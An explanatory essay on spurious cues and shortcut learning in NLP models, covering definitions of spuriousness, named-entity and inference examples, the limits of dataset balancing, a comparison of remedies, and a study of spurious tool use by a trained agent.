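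*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) mainly distinguishes between cues that are irrelevant to the label and cues that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. The name "Spielberg" is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Negation belongs to the second group. For example, if the premise says a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but nobody could work that out with "not" blanked out.

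Joshi and colleagues measure this with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** how likely the label is to change if another word that fits the sentence replaces the cue.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** how likely the label is to appear if someone adds the cue to an example that has neither the cue nor the label.

"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" defines a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature to a text would change the label to the one associated with that feature. The paper acknowledges that this makes almost everything in language somewhat spurious, because context can override nearly any word. Calculating the probability also requires people to relabel the altered sentences, so the definition is more useful for sorting cues than for measuring how spurious they are.

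### Four cues under each definition

This table applies the four ideas to cues from the earlier experiments. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Cue | Predicts a label alone? | Does the link hold in other text? | Should the answer stay the same without it? | Necessary or sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr." before a surname | Yes, person | Yes, where the word occurs | Usually | Seldom necessary, nearly sufficient |
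| A sports score beside a country | Yes, organisation | Only with the same format and labelling rule | No | Usually necessary, nearly sufficient in CoNLL |
| "Madrid" | Yes, location | Mostly, but less on sports pages | Only if the sentence settles the type | Necessary if the sentence leaves the type open, not sufficient |
| "Not" in a hypothesis | Yes, contradiction | The meaning does, the link may not | Often no | Often necessary, not sufficient |

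All four cues break Gardner and colleagues' rule, so the rule can't be used to distinguish them. For NER, the rule would also require data in which "Madrid" is no more likely to be a city than any other word. News data like that would be unusual, though a set of deliberately ambiguous names comes closer to meeting the requirement.

In any English text, the name after "Mr." is nearly always a person's, but by Agarwal and colleagues' count, titles are far more common in MUC-6 than in CoNLL. A tagger that had learned to label a name as a person only when it follows a title would therefore miss many people in CoNLL, but it would seldom mislabel other things as people. A tagger should still use titles, because "Ford declined to comment" could be about a company unless "Mr." comes before the name.

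The link between a sports score and an entity label can change from one dataset to another. In "France 0 Italy 1", the countries are organisations only under CoNLL's labelling rule, and another project's annotators could reasonably label them as locations. A tagger that applied CoNLL's rule to that project's data would give wrong answers, whereas the tagger that relies on "Mr." gives no answer when the title is missing. Even within CoNLL, a score doesn't always indicate an organisation, because tennis results have people's names beside the numbers.

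Reading "Madrid" as a city is a reasonable guess, but a good reader drops it when the rest of the sentence shows otherwise. In "Madrid won her first campaign in 1978", the name refers to a person, and the label should stay the same if "Smith" replaces "Madrid". In "Madrid was wonderful", the name is nearly all the evidence a reader has.

The word "not" has a stable meaning, but its link with contradiction comes largely from how people wrote the data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced datasets but not in text people produced under more natural conditions.

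"Shortcut" therefore describes the rule a model follows better than the word it relies on. A tagger has a shortcut if it can't recognise Weston without "Mr.", but not if it uses the title when it's there and other evidence when it isn't.

### Why training finds these cues

The cues are frequent and easy to learn, and few training examples contradict them. A single word or a count of shared words is a much simpler pattern than the relationship between two sentences, so a model is likely to learn it early.

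The cue stays in place when few training examples contradict it. In MNLI, the word-overlap rule was right for 89% of the examples it applied to. Suppose a model has learned to give entailment a probability of 0.89 whenever the words match. In 89% of these cases, training pushes the probability up with a strength of 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, and in the other 11% it pushes the probability down with a strength of 0.89. These pushes cancel out, since 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.11 × 0.89. Training then stops changing how much the model relies on overlap, and the model can improve only by learning what sets the exceptions apart, from a small number of examples.

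Gardner and colleagues show why more data from the same source doesn't reduce bias. They describe a writer who produces unbiased examples but, whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels, discards the example with probability r and writes another. Among the kept examples that contain the word, the share with the other label is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that share is two thirds, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect, and presumably easier to learn.

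A model can also fail when its training data doesn't link a feature to a label. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs that shared most of their words, with equal numbers of each label, so overlap didn't predict the label. The model still did badly on pairs that shared few words, especially entailments. They suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A model can infer "the entire week" from "the whole week" using synonyms, but to infer that someone living in northern Canada lives in a cold place, it has to know that northern Canada is cold.

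The same problem affects tests. When two sentences shared their words but the first did not entail the second, RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of pairs from HANS and 93.6% of pairs from MNLI. BERT was right on 12.9% and 82.5%, respectively. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the models' errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap rule. The MNLI figures may be too high, since many of these pairs in MNLI contain a negation that reveals the answer.

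### The limits of balancing

Researchers can balance a dataset by adding or removing examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this can't remove every spurious correlation and that trying to would be a mistake.

Their example is a training set of four short reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. But a model can still memorise the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good".

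Balancing the pairs as well would solve that problem but leave nothing to learn, because each of the four reviews would have to appear with both labels. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information in the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove the harmful links and keep the useful ones.

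They doubt that anyone should want to find it. Much of people's knowledge of the world consists of defaults that context can override. The question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" has one answer by default and another in a conversation about *The West Wing*. A model that had unlearned the default would be worse at answering the plain question. The same goes for "Madrid was wonderful". They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm.

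The argument holds against complete balancing, which few people attempt. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that partial balancing often helps, as it did when Ma and colleagues changed the mix of names and contexts.

Gardner and colleagues show that when people balance data by making small changes to existing examples, the edits should change the label about half the time. They compared a set of edited yes-or-no questions with a set of edited film reviews. In the questions, a typical word came with a changed label in 43% of its edited examples, and nearly all the links between words and labels disappeared. In the reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the links were about as common as before.

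Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, models that can decline to answer, and a few worked examples in place of large training sets. They gave a RoBERTa classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". A model that could abstain might do better, and some recent models decline to answer when a text doesn't contain the answer. The case for worked examples looks weaker, because GPT-3's answers depended less on MNLI's premises when its prompt included worked examples.

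### What the remedies cost

The remedies in the earlier experiments differ more in what a developer needs in order to use them than in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy.

| Remedy | Result on a harder test | Cost on the ordinary test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, noise and frozen layers | Ambiguous names: 75.6 → 89.7 | 0.1 points | Names marked in the training text |
| Rebalancing names and contexts | Ambiguous names: 44.5 → 55.7 | 1.5 points | Extra classifiers to measure the information in each |
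| More labelled pairs per sentence | RoBERTa on false pairs: 68.0 → 82.6 | Almost none | Labelling by hand |
| Subtracting the names-only prediction | LUKE with new names: 44.4 → 47.9 | 0.8 points | Three runs for every sentence |
| Training on replaced names | LUKE with new names: 44.4 → 62.4 | 0.9 points | Copies of each sentence |
| Swapped premises | T5's changed answers: 71.5 → 99.7 | None | Almost nothing |
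| Training beside a weak model | BERT on HANS: 52 → 65 | Up to 1.2 points | A known cue |
| A hint in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of rare names: 0.78 → 0.95 | Not measured | A known weakness |

Most of these methods resemble the tests used to evaluate them, so a developer would probably see smaller gains on a new problem. Swapped premises are the clearest case, because T5 learned to do exactly what the test checks.

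None of these methods removes the cue from the model, and trying to remove it can hurt performance. In *UNMASK*, mathematically erasing the directions that represent the confirmed cues lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points and brought no useful gain. Joshi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's representations, but not when they removed an artificial cue, a pair of exclamation marks. This fits their distinction between cues that are necessary for the right answer and cues that aren't. A model can't represent "not good" without representing "not", so erasing a necessary cue also destroys the combinations that give the right answer.

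Finding a cue inside a model doesn't prove that a remedy failed. After Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data, word overlap was as easy to detect in RoBERTa's representations as before, but exclamation marks had become much harder to detect.

A milder approach is to penalise a model during training for relying on a cue. Veitch and colleagues tried this with negation in MNLI and found that the right penalty depends on how the data were produced. In MNLI, crowd workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. A penalty that ignored the label didn't help, but one that compared predictions with and without negation among examples with the same label greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, with a small loss in overall accuracy.

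### Tool-using agents

The pattern can also appear when a model chooses what to do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps, and rewarded it only for correct answers. In some training runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant label, such as one that looked like a web-index reference. When the researchers added the same label to school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% and 84.4%), so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the problem. The effect almost vanished when no more than 70% of the labelled training examples were factual questions. Labels that suggested code, attached to the maths problems, caused no comparable rise in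 needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model improved at the factual questions during training but not at the maths, and so never learned a reliable habit of running Python that the label could trigger. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because they tested one small model on artificial data with a single run per condition. They reduced the needless searches to almost zero, without lowering overall accuracy, by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and penalising those that weren't.
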